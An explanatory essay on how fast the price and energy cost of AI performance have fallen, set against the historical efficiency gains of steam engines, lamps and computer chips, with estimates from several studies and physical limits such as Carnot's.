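Zhu (2026) applied this method in *The Price of Intelligence* to list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a fall of about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave central estimates between 1.4- and 2.4-fold. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no fall from January to July 2026.

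In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found a faster fall in price than Zhu did, at 71 percent a year (3.4-fold) on the marketplace OpenRouter between early 2024 and late 2026. They gave more weight to heavily used models, while Zhu counted every listing equally. When Zhu weighted a small sample of 56 models by use, the estimated fall in 2025 rose from 7-fold to 22-fold, so weighting probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

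In both studies, nearly all of the fall in price comes from new models. Sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues counted each model once a week and found a price change in only 3.5 percent of cases. A customer who stays with the same model therefore gains almost nothing from the trend.

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | tokens, cheapest model at a score | 9- to 900-fold |
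| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark runs, cost-performance frontier | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | tokens at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | tokens at constant quality, unweighted | 1.7-fold |

The low figures at the bottom of the table are compatible with the higher ones. A model can become cheaper per task by using fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath, and a price per token misses that saving. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and were too uncertain to show whether that price had risen or fallen. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's analysis from August 2026, used measured costs per task and found a 30-fold fall in one year.

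A reasonable estimate is that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 10-fold a year for someone who picks the cheapest adequate model for each job and switches often. The average buyer's saving has probably been several times smaller.

### Competition, hardware and algorithms

A price can fall because sellers accept lower profits, because chips get cheaper, or because a model needs less computation. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to help separate these causes. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and a fall in price should mostly reflect better technology.

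Among open-weight models, the price of achieving a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. To separate out the effect of hardware, the researchers assumed that hardware of the same performance becomes 30 percent cheaper each year, a 1.4-fold improvement. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a yearly fall of about 3.2-fold attributed to algorithms. The competition figures in the table are the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models.

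| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" here means every technical improvement outside hardware, including distillation. The rate is close to the roughly threefold yearly improvement that several studies found for training, but the two rates can differ because overtraining makes a model more efficient to run and less efficient to train.

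The split relies on some doubtful assumptions. Closed models may have improved faster for technical reasons, in which case the method wrongly attributes the extra improvement to competition. Hosts of open-weight models may also have cut their own margins. The 3-fold figure also covers only models on the cost-performance frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the assumed gain from hardware and leaves no decline to attribute to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that models off the frontier serve other aims, such as speed, but the 3-fold figure still describes the most economical models and not typical ones.

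### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of running the best models to the growing amount of inference that each further gain requires. Reasoning models made such spending possible. They become more accurate on many tasks the longer they think, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains, so a developer can get a higher score by spending more on each answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI ran a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in December 2024 at about $3,000 per task.

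Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending. Among models on the cost-performance frontier, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose 3.7-fold a year. At constant cost they rose about 2-fold, so about half of the progress, measured in logarithms, accompanied more expensive answers. For mathematics and programming, the share was roughly 15 to 20 percent. The 3- to 18-fold range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so it is much better evidence of the trend's direction than of its speed.

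### Whether inference will remain a burden

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this rise in cost changes the economics of AI. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If progress depends on longer reasoning, better performance will permanently raise the cost of each use, and a company cannot spread that cost over all its users as it can the cost of training. Ord also argues that performance improves slowly with more reinforcement learning, which makes the training expensive too.

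Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems to be a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning. But it replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not persist. It adds that little public data exists on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

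The two positions mostly concern different buyers. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. A buyer whose task stays the same can wait for the lower price. A company that always needs the strongest model, for research or to keep up with competitors, moves to a more expensive one each time the old one becomes cheap. Ord's argument fits that company well, and the evidence of rising frontier costs supports it.

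A developer that wants to stay competitive has to pay repeatedly for training as well as for inference. Falling prices come from new models, and each one needs its own training. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks and that developers stop serving a model after about sixteen months.

### Objections to the price figures

Many AI companies lose money, so investor subsidies could explain some of the fall in price, as a reader objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. A constant subsidy would make AI look too cheap without affecting the trend. Only a growing subsidy would make the price fall faster than the cost. Suppose the true cost fell 5-fold a year and the price 13-fold. The price would then fall 2.6-fold a year relative to the cost, and a seller that began by charging exactly its costs would be charging about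 6 percent of them after three years. Subsidies of that size across a whole market are unlikely, especially for open-weight models, whose hosts compete mainly on price. Subsidies could still account for a smaller part of the fall, and a price that covers the cost of running a model may not cover the cost of training it.

Tuning models to benchmarks is a more serious problem, because it makes cheap models look more capable than they are. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models from different years, which could mean that later models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the estimated distances between them, which a price index depends on. In the version of the index that takes capability scores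 at face value, the yearly fall in price shrank from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Studies that follow a single score on a public benchmark have the same weakness and no comparable check.

Another reader pointed out that real work also involves retries, supporting software and a person who approves the result. Cost-of-pass assumes that recognising a correct answer is free, which is true of a benchmark with an answer key but seldom true of a legal contract or a change to a company's software. If someone has to check every attempt, the formula becomes

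cost per accepted result = (cost of attempt + cost of checking) / probability of success

Suppose an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $20, and half of the attempts succeed. Each accepted result then costs $60. If the model becomes 13 times cheaper, that cost falls only to about $42. Raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent at the old price would lower it to $33. For work of this kind, a more reliable model can save more than a much cheaper one, and the cost of each accepted result falls far less than benchmark prices do.

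### Energy per answer

Energy use, unlike price, does not depend on profit margins, but there is less evidence about it. Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt is one of the few that an operator has measured on its own service. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about 0.0024 cents. Luna's price of 0.04 cents for a science question is about 17 times as much. The two prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that electricity is a small part of even a very low price, so prices can change a lot without any change in energy use.

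The best evidence on a more constant task comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured "intelligence per watt", roughly a model's accuracy relative to the power it draws, for models that run on local machines. Gundlach and colleagues report that the study found a 3.1-fold improvement from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, and they present this as similar to their own estimate of 3-fold a year for algorithms. But 3.1-fold over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold yearly fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest band of scores.

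Google's reported 33-fold fall in median energy per prompt in one year is far faster, but it is not for a fixed task. The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If one prompt in a hundred took 1,000 times as much energy as each of the others, it would account for about 90 percent of the total without changing the median.

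## Steam engines and lamps

Efficiency records for steam engines and lamps go back centuries, while those for AI cover little more than a decade. The first practical steam engine turned roughly half a percent of its fuel's energy into useful work, while the best modern power station turns about 64 percent into electricity. An LED gives over a thousand times as much light per watt as a candle. Most of the improvement in both technologies came from a succession of new designs, and both have physical limits that engineers can calculate.

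### Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which tilted a large beam and raised the pump rod at its other end. The engine wasted most of its fuel because each jet cooled the cylinder and the next steam had to reheat it. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts its thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work, at 0.5 percent.

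Engineers of the time used a measure called duty, which James Watt devised. An engine's duty is the weight of water in pounds that it can lift by one foot while burning one bushel of coal. An engine that raises 100,000 pounds of water by 50 feet on one bushel has a duty of 5 million. For coal of average quality, *The Development of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) gives two approximate conversions:

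- thermal efficiency in percent ≈ 0.15 × duty in millions
- pounds of coal per horsepower-hour ≈ 170 / duty in millions

A horsepower-hour is about three-quarters of a kilowatt-hour. Duty is a slightly uneven measure because a bushel is a volume. A bushel of the Welsh coal that Cornish mines burned weighed 94 pounds, compared with 84 for Newcastle coal, so Cornish engines got about 12 percent more coal by weight from each bushel.

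In 1769 Newcomen engines had an average duty of 5.59 million, or an efficiency of about 0.8 percent. John Smeaton then built an experimental engine at home and varied one part at a time while keeping the others the same, much as Gundlach and colleagues later did with transformers. His improved engine of 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million, or 1.4 percent efficiency, with the same basic design.

Watt found a problem that no such adjustment could solve. Saving fuel required a hot cylinder, but some of the injected water boiled in a hot cylinder and spoiled the vacuum, which reduced the engine's power. In 1765 he solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. The first full-size engines followed in 1776, after John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough. These engines had a duty of about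 18 million, and later ones reached 26 million, or 3.9 percent. In Smeaton's own tests, Watt's design needed 8.8 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, half as much as the best Newcomen engine, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018).

Watt believed that the perfect engine would use one cylinder of steam at atmospheric pressure for each stroke, and he strongly opposed high pressures. His patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, was so broad that it also obstructed rivals with other designs.

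### High pressure and expansive working

The next large gain came from using high-pressure steam "expansively". A valve shuts off the steam supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way. Each stroke does somewhat less work but uses much less steam, because steam that flows in throughout the stroke leaves for the condenser with much of its pressure unused. Watt had suggested expansive working in 1769, but it saves little at low pressure.

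Engineers in Cornwall combined the two ideas in the early nineteenth century. They had a strong reason to save fuel, because the county's tin and copper mines needed constant pumping and their coal came from Wales by sea. According to Merchants and Mechanics, improvements to Watt's engine had cut coal use to 3.5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the mid-1830s. That is equivalent to a duty of about 49 million, or an efficiency of 7 percent.

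Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, report that engineers widely discussed the Cornish engine's fuel savings from the start but seldom adopted the engine outside Cornwall. Prejudice, fear of high pressure and cost all played a part. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, notes that high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Mills with cheap coal also had less to gain from them than Cornish mines did.

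### Lean's Engine Reporter

From 1811, Cornish mine owners sponsored a monthly publication that listed the duty, technical details and operating procedures of the county's pumping engines. They put Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, in charge, and people came to call it *Lean's Engine Reporter*. It let anyone see which engines performed best and how they differed from the rest.

Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that this open comparison made engines improve faster. Engineers had no theory that could predict how a change would affect performance, so they worked from experience. Cornish engines ran day and night, and faults in a new design often appeared only after long use. With the *Reporter*, each engineer could learn from everyone else's trials. Average and best duty rose much faster after publication began, until the gains started to shrink in about 1846.

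The mining business encouraged this openness. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they profited from better engines across the county. Engineers worked from one commission to the next, and a high published duty helped them win more work.

Many Cornish inventors stopped taking out patents. Arthur Woolf had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1804, and most mines waited for the patent to expire in 1818 before installing one. In 1823 Woolf left an important new valve unpatented. James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine in 1841. It achieved the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but mine owners and other engineers avoided it because of the patent.

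Nuvolari also points out that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent between 1813 and 1852. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the county's count fell only from 12 to 9 and the second period was much shorter. Its share fell so far because patenting elsewhere rose more than eightfold.

The effect of the *Reporter* is also hard to separate from other causes. Watt's patent had expired eleven years earlier, high-pressure engines were new, and coal was expensive. Engines in the northern textile districts, which had no such publication, improved more slowly, but coal was also cheaper there. The *Reporter* probably sped up progress, since the average engine could improve so quickly only if engineers copied what worked, but the size of its effect is unknown. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which every record comes with its code, is a close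 modern equivalent.

### The Carnot limit

In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the duties reported from Cornwall broke the laws of nature. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, an efficiency of about 6.6 percent, but the Cornish engines were exceeding it. The calculation relied on the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that nothing could create or destroy.

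The efficiency of steam engines has a limit, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the principle behind it in 1824. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he asked whether improvements in steam engines had "an assignable limit". He concluded that an engine produces work only when heat passes from a hot body to a colder one, and that the most work it can produce depends on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on the substance inside the engine.

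Carnot's argument begins with an ideal engine that can also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If a better engine got more work from the same flow of heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the hot body. The two engines together would then produce the remaining work forever without using any fuel. Since that is impossible, no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one.

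Carnot also believed in caloric and thought that all the heat reached the cold body. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius corrected this, showing that part of the heat turns into work, and the limit survived the correction. In its modern form it is

maximum efficiency = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Steam at atmospheric pressure is at 100°C, or 373 K. With a condenser at 40°C, or 313 K, the maximum is 60/373, or 16 percent. Watt's later engines therefore achieved about a quarter of what was possible at their temperatures.

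The formula also explains why high pressure helps. Water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, so the steam starts hotter. At 200 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, steam is at about 198°C, and the limit with the same condenser rises to 34 percent. The Cornish engineers had raised the limit without knowing of it, since few engineers knew of Carnot's work before William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) drew attention to it in 1848.

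### Compound engines and turbines

Higher pressures created a new problem because steam cools as it expands. If all the expansion takes place in one cylinder, the walls cool too and condense part of the next charge of steam. A compound engine divides the expansion between a small high-pressure cylinder and a larger low-pressure one, so neither changes temperature as much. Jonathan Hornblower patented the design in 1781, but it saves much fuel only above about 60 pounds per square inch, and it was not widely used until the 1840s and 1850s.

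Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) calls the double-cylinder engine the last major change in the structure of piston steam engines, and describes the gains after Watt as less dramatic than his own. Each later improvement was smaller than Watt's, but together they raised efficiency more. Watt's engine was roughly twice as efficient as Smeaton's, while the best steam engines of the early twentieth century reached 25 percent efficiency, more than six times that of Watt's later engines.

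Power stations replaced pistons with steam turbines, in which steam spins a bladed shaft, and the best of these plants eventually reached about 40 percent efficiency. Today's combined-cycle plants are more efficient because they use two kinds of turbine. Burning gas drives a gas turbine at a much higher temperature than a boiler can give to steam, and the exhaust is still hot enough to boil water for a steam turbine.

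| Engine | Thermal efficiency | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1712 | 0.5% | atmosphere drives a piston |
| Smeaton, 1772 | 1.4% | better proportions |
| Watt, from 1776 | 2.7–3.9% | separate condenser |
| Improved engines, mid-1830s | 7% | high pressure and expansion |
| Best steam engines, early 1900s | 25% | very high pressure, compounding |
| Steam-turbine plants | about 40% | blades instead of pistons, hotter steam |
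| Combined-cycle record, 2024 | 64% | gas and steam turbines together |

Recent gains in the efficiency of combined cycle power plants have been small, with the record rising by less than 6 percent of its 2011 value. Siemens set a record of 60.75 percent in 2011 and raised it to about 61.5 percent in 2016, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*. GE (2018) reported 63.08 percent at a plant in Japan, but this was a gross figure, which ignores the electricity the plant itself uses. The current record is 64.18 percent, set at Keadby in England in May 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. Outside companies evaluated that result after a correction to standard conditions, according to Modern Power Systems.

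If the gas enters the turbine at about 1,500°C and the surroundings are at 15°C, the Carnot limit is 84 percent. A perfect plant at those temperatures would be only 1.3 times as efficient as the record holder. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but the turbine blades have to withstand the heat.

From Newcomen to Keadby, efficiency rose about 128-fold in 312 years, doubling roughly every 45 years. Costs fell at a similar pace. Crafts found that the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910, adjusted for inflation. He concludes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that burning coal more efficiently raises the total demand for it.

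### From candles to LEDs

A lamp's efficiency, or luminous efficacy, is the number of lumens it gives per watt of power. Lumens measure light as the human eye perceives it, so a watt of green light gives many more lumens than a watt of deep red, and infrared gives none. A candle gives about 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) traced the history of artificial light from ancient fires to modern bulbs, partly by testing old kinds of lamp with a light meter. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reproduces many of his results, which fill every row of the table except the last. The LED figure in the last row comes from *By the numbers*, a post on a forum for lighting enthusiasts.

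| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale-wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 |
| White LED, about 2010 | 150 |

The 1883 electric bulb gave ten times as much light per watt as the gas lamp, but the bulb's watts measure electricity and the lamp's measure heat from fuel. If the engine and generator turned 10 percent of the coal's heat into electricity, the bulb gave only 0.26 lumens per watt of fuel, about the same as gas. The gains from better engines and better lamps multiplied. Power from a plant as efficient as Keadby would give the LED in the table about 96 lumens per watt of fuel, if none were lost in transmission.

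A filament bulb produces light by heating a wire until it glows. *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013) calculates that at 2,800 K, only 6 percent of a glowing body's radiation is visible and almost all the rest is infrared. This limits the bulb to about 15 lumens per watt. A hotter wire would be more efficient, but tungsten melts at about 3,700 K, and no simple glowing body at any temperature can exceed 96 lumens per watt, which is far below the limit for light in general.

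Fluorescent lamps avoid emitting most of their energy as infrared. Electricity makes mercury vapour emit ultraviolet light, and a coating on the glass turns this into visible light. Each ultraviolet photon carries about twice the energy of a visible one, so the conversion loses about half the energy. In an LED, electrons in a semiconductor give off visible light directly, usually blue, and a coating converts some of it to other colours to make white.

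### The labour price of light

Nordhaus measured the price of light in hours of work, which allows comparisons between periods with different currencies and wages. The unit is 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a candle gives in 77 hours. Palaeolithic people had to work for 58 hours to get it, mostly gathering wood. By the early 1800s it took a little over 6 hours, and by 1867 it took 1.1, according to the think tank AIER.

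A compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 needed about 15 watt-hours of electricity to give the same light. At American prices and wages then, an average worker earned enough to pay for that in less than half a second. The labour price had fallen about 50,000-fold since the early 1800s, halving about every 12 years.

Better lamps explain only part of this. The compact fluorescent lamp gave about 680 times as much light per watt as the candle, and the remaining 75-fold fall came from cheaper energy and higher wages. British data show a similar total. According to *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson), lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while income per person rose 15-fold. Light therefore became at least 45,000 times cheaper relative to income, and people used far more of it.

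Official price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuel, not the price of the light itself. Nordhaus found that they overstated the growth in the price of light since the early 1800s by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

Suppose an hour of good light costs $1 with candles, and electric bulbs then arrive and provide the same light for 10 cents, with neither price changing over time. A statistician whose price index tracks candles until most people have switched, and bulbs from then on, finds no change in any year. The index misses the tenfold fall because it never compares candles with bulbs. Three missed falls of this size would make the index wrong by a factor of 1,000.

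This kind of correction works unusually well for light because a meter can measure it. Even so, lumens leave out other advantages of electric bulbs, such as safety and freedom from smoke. AI prices are harder to correct because nearly all of their decline comes from new models, and capability is much harder to measure than light.

### The limit on lumens per watt

The highest possible efficacy is 683 lumens per watt, for pure green light at the wavelength the eye is most sensitive to. Under such a lamp, everything would look green or black. White light has to include red and blue, which the eye registers less strongly, so its limit is lower.

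Murphy calculated this limit by taking the spectrum of a glowing body, such as the Sun, and removing the parts that contribute little to vision. The efficacy of an ideal lamp depends on how much red and blue remain. For light that looks white and shows colours accurately, the limit is between 250 and 370 lumens per watt. Warm white light reaches the top of this range because it still looks white after losing more of its red. Earlier researchers found that a mixture of four exact colours could reach 408 lumens per watt, but small errors in the mixture would spoil it.

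A lamp's actual efficacy is this ideal value for its spectrum multiplied by the share of electricity that becomes light. In 2013, Murphy tested a small LED lamp whose spectrum would have allowed 341 lumens per watt. It gave 57, because it turned only 17 percent of its electricity into light.

LEDs on sale by about 2010 produced 150 lumens per watt, which is 40 to 60 percent of Murphy's limit. Laboratory devices are much closer. The American company Cree has announced a white LED with 303 lumens per watt, according to the forum discussion *What is the highest theoretical LED efficiency?*. That is 82 percent of 370, the upper end of Murphy's range, and above the lower end, so its light probably renders colours less accurately than the strictest standard would require.

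### How new designs overtook old ones

Progress within one design was often slow. By the figures in *By the numbers*, filament bulbs went from 1.5 to 16 lumens per watt in 130 years, doubling about every 38 years, and fluorescent lamps took 60 years to go from 50 to 100. White LEDs went from 5 to 150 in about 14 years, doubling roughly every three years.

The first white LEDs, which went on sale in 1996, produced 5 lumens per watt, about a third as much as an ordinary filament bulb and far less than a fluorescent lamp. Hornblower's compound engine likewise performed no better than Watt's until boilers could supply steam at higher pressure. Anyone who judged these new designs by their early performance would have underestimated them. A forecast based only on the mature design would also have missed the next rise in efficiency.

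People also underestimated how efficient a technology could become when they mistook the limits of a design or theory for the limits of nature. Watt made this mistake with steam at atmospheric pressure, and Palmer with a duty of 44 million. Some LED engineers once considered 200 lumens per watt the theoretical maximum, but laboratory devices passed it in 2010.

The limits that Carnot and Murphy calculated are firmer because they do not depend on how the engine or lamp works inside. They also show that little room is left for improvement. Good-quality white light at 150 lumens per watt can become at most about 2.5 times as efficient, which is less than one and a half more doublings.

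## Computer chips

Computing became cheaper much faster than light or steam power did. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, and 73 trillion relative to wages.

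Nearly all of the fall came after about 1944. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even in 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo won four out of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. Electronic computers then replaced mechanical ones. They used vacuum tubes at first, then transistors and, from 1971, microprocessors. The table gives Nordhaus's logarithmic growth rates as yearly factors.

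| Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 1.4-fold | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 1.2-fold | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |

Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the middle of the period. The rates also depend on the benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose 1.9-fold a year by the study's main measure and 1.7-fold by a set of tests designed for personal computers. Both rates are far slower than the roughly 10-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance.

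### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

The circuits on a chip consist of transistors, tiny electrical switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, describes what the industry achieved and is not a law of nature.

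*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years. Many people, including Nordhaus, give Moore's revised doubling time as 18 months, but at that rate the Pentium 4 would have had 1.5 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, so the two-year pace held on average for half a century. Part of the increase came from larger chips, and the H100 is unusually large at 814 square millimetres.

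Packing in more transistors would have been of limited use if each had kept using the same amount of power, because the chip would have overheated. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly

E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent and lower the voltage by 30 percent as well. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, so each switch takes only 0.34 times as much energy. A smaller transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, which brings its power to 0.49 times the old level. Since it takes up half the area, twice as many fit in the same space. The new chip has twice the transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and produces no more heat.

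### Why Dennard scaling broke down

This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls gradually, at room temperature by at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts. A threshold of 300 millivolts can therefore cut the current 100,000-fold when the transistor is off, while one of 180 millivolts can cut it only 1,000-fold. A chip that runs on a lower voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast, so its transistors leak far more current when off.

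*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage was about 0.01 percent of switching power when the smallest features on a chip measured 1 micrometre, and about 10 percent when they measured 0.1 micrometres. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit.) Industry forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to exceed switching power within the decade.

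That never happened, partly because in the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and shuts off the current much better. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion transistors of the older kind would leak 520 watts, and 80 billion FinFETs about 0.01 watts. But the supply voltage has barely changed. It is still around 0.7 volts, and the industry's roadmap projects 0.6 volts by 2037, which would cut switching energy by only 27 percent.

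If the voltage stays the same, a 30 percent shrink reduces the energy per switch by only 30 percent. A chip with twice as many transistors then produces 1.4 times as much heat, even at the old speed. Chip designers responded by holding clock speeds down and putting several processors on each chip. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample for 2000 to 2006 ran at 1.8 billion cycles per second. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion, although some desktop processors are faster.

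Wires added to the problem. At the same voltage, charging a centimetre of wire on a chip took about as much energy in 2022 as in 2007, and chips now contain kilometres of wire. In a 2004 study, wires used roughly half of the switching power, and Ho and colleagues think wires now probably use more than the transistors do.

### Koomey's law

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues measured how many computations a machine running at full load could do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that the number doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. This trend became known as Koomey's law. Like the fall in cost, it began with vacuum tubes, long before chips existed.

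The average includes a slowdown after 2000. Koomey's later work, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years up to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At the earlier rate, efficiency grows about 100-fold in a decade, compared with about 13-fold at the later rate. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, have also doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, at a fixed numerical precision of 32 bits.

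### From mainframes to phones

The mainframe computers of the 1950s and 1960s filled rooms and served whole organisations. Minicomputers such as the PDP-8 of 1965, which cost under $20,000, brought computing to individual laboratories and departments. Personal computers followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and smartphones in the 2000s. People often cite this history as a precedent for AI, and expect that models that now need a data centre will later run on laptops and phones.

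In Nordhaus's figures, the median machine of the 1980s had only twice the computing power of its 1970s counterpart and half the memory. But the cost of a unit of computing power fell 12-fold, probably because small, cheap personal computers had joined the large machines in the sample. Much of the decade's progress therefore went into making computers more affordable rather than more powerful.

Even so, the largest computers kept growing. ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, used about 150 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, more than 6,000 times as much. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice that by January 2028.

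Most of the growth in AI supercomputer performance comes from building larger machines. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025, while their power use and hardware cost doubled each year. Performance per watt therefore rose only 25% a year, doubling about every three years.

A lot of computing also moved back from personal machines to large shared ones. Email, documents and photographs that people once kept on their own computers are now mostly stored on companies' servers, and many phone apps only display the results of computation done elsewhere. A personal computer is idle for most of the day, while a data centre can keep its machines busy by spreading many users' work across them. AI benefits even more from sharing because a chip can process many users' requests in one batch.

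The history of computing is good evidence that small devices will run AI that once needed a data centre, as gaming graphics cards already do, but not that data centres will shrink. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the major designers' AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Phone makers also cannot count on the rapid hardware gains that made personal computers possible. Suppose a phone can use 5 watts for AI, compared with 700 for an H100. Matching the H100's performance on 5 watts would require a 140-fold gain in energy efficiency, which would take 19 years at the current pace, compared with 11 at the pace before 2000. If capable AI reaches phones much sooner, it will be mainly because models need less computation.

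A shortage of computing power could speed up the move to smaller models. Epoch AI suggests that demand may outgrow supply, raising the price of the best models and pushing everyday users towards cheaper ones. But a small model can also run in a data centre, often more cheaply.

### How AI chips kept improving

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI found that the gains were uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending. Since Dennard scaling ended, designers have relied more on changing what the transistors do.

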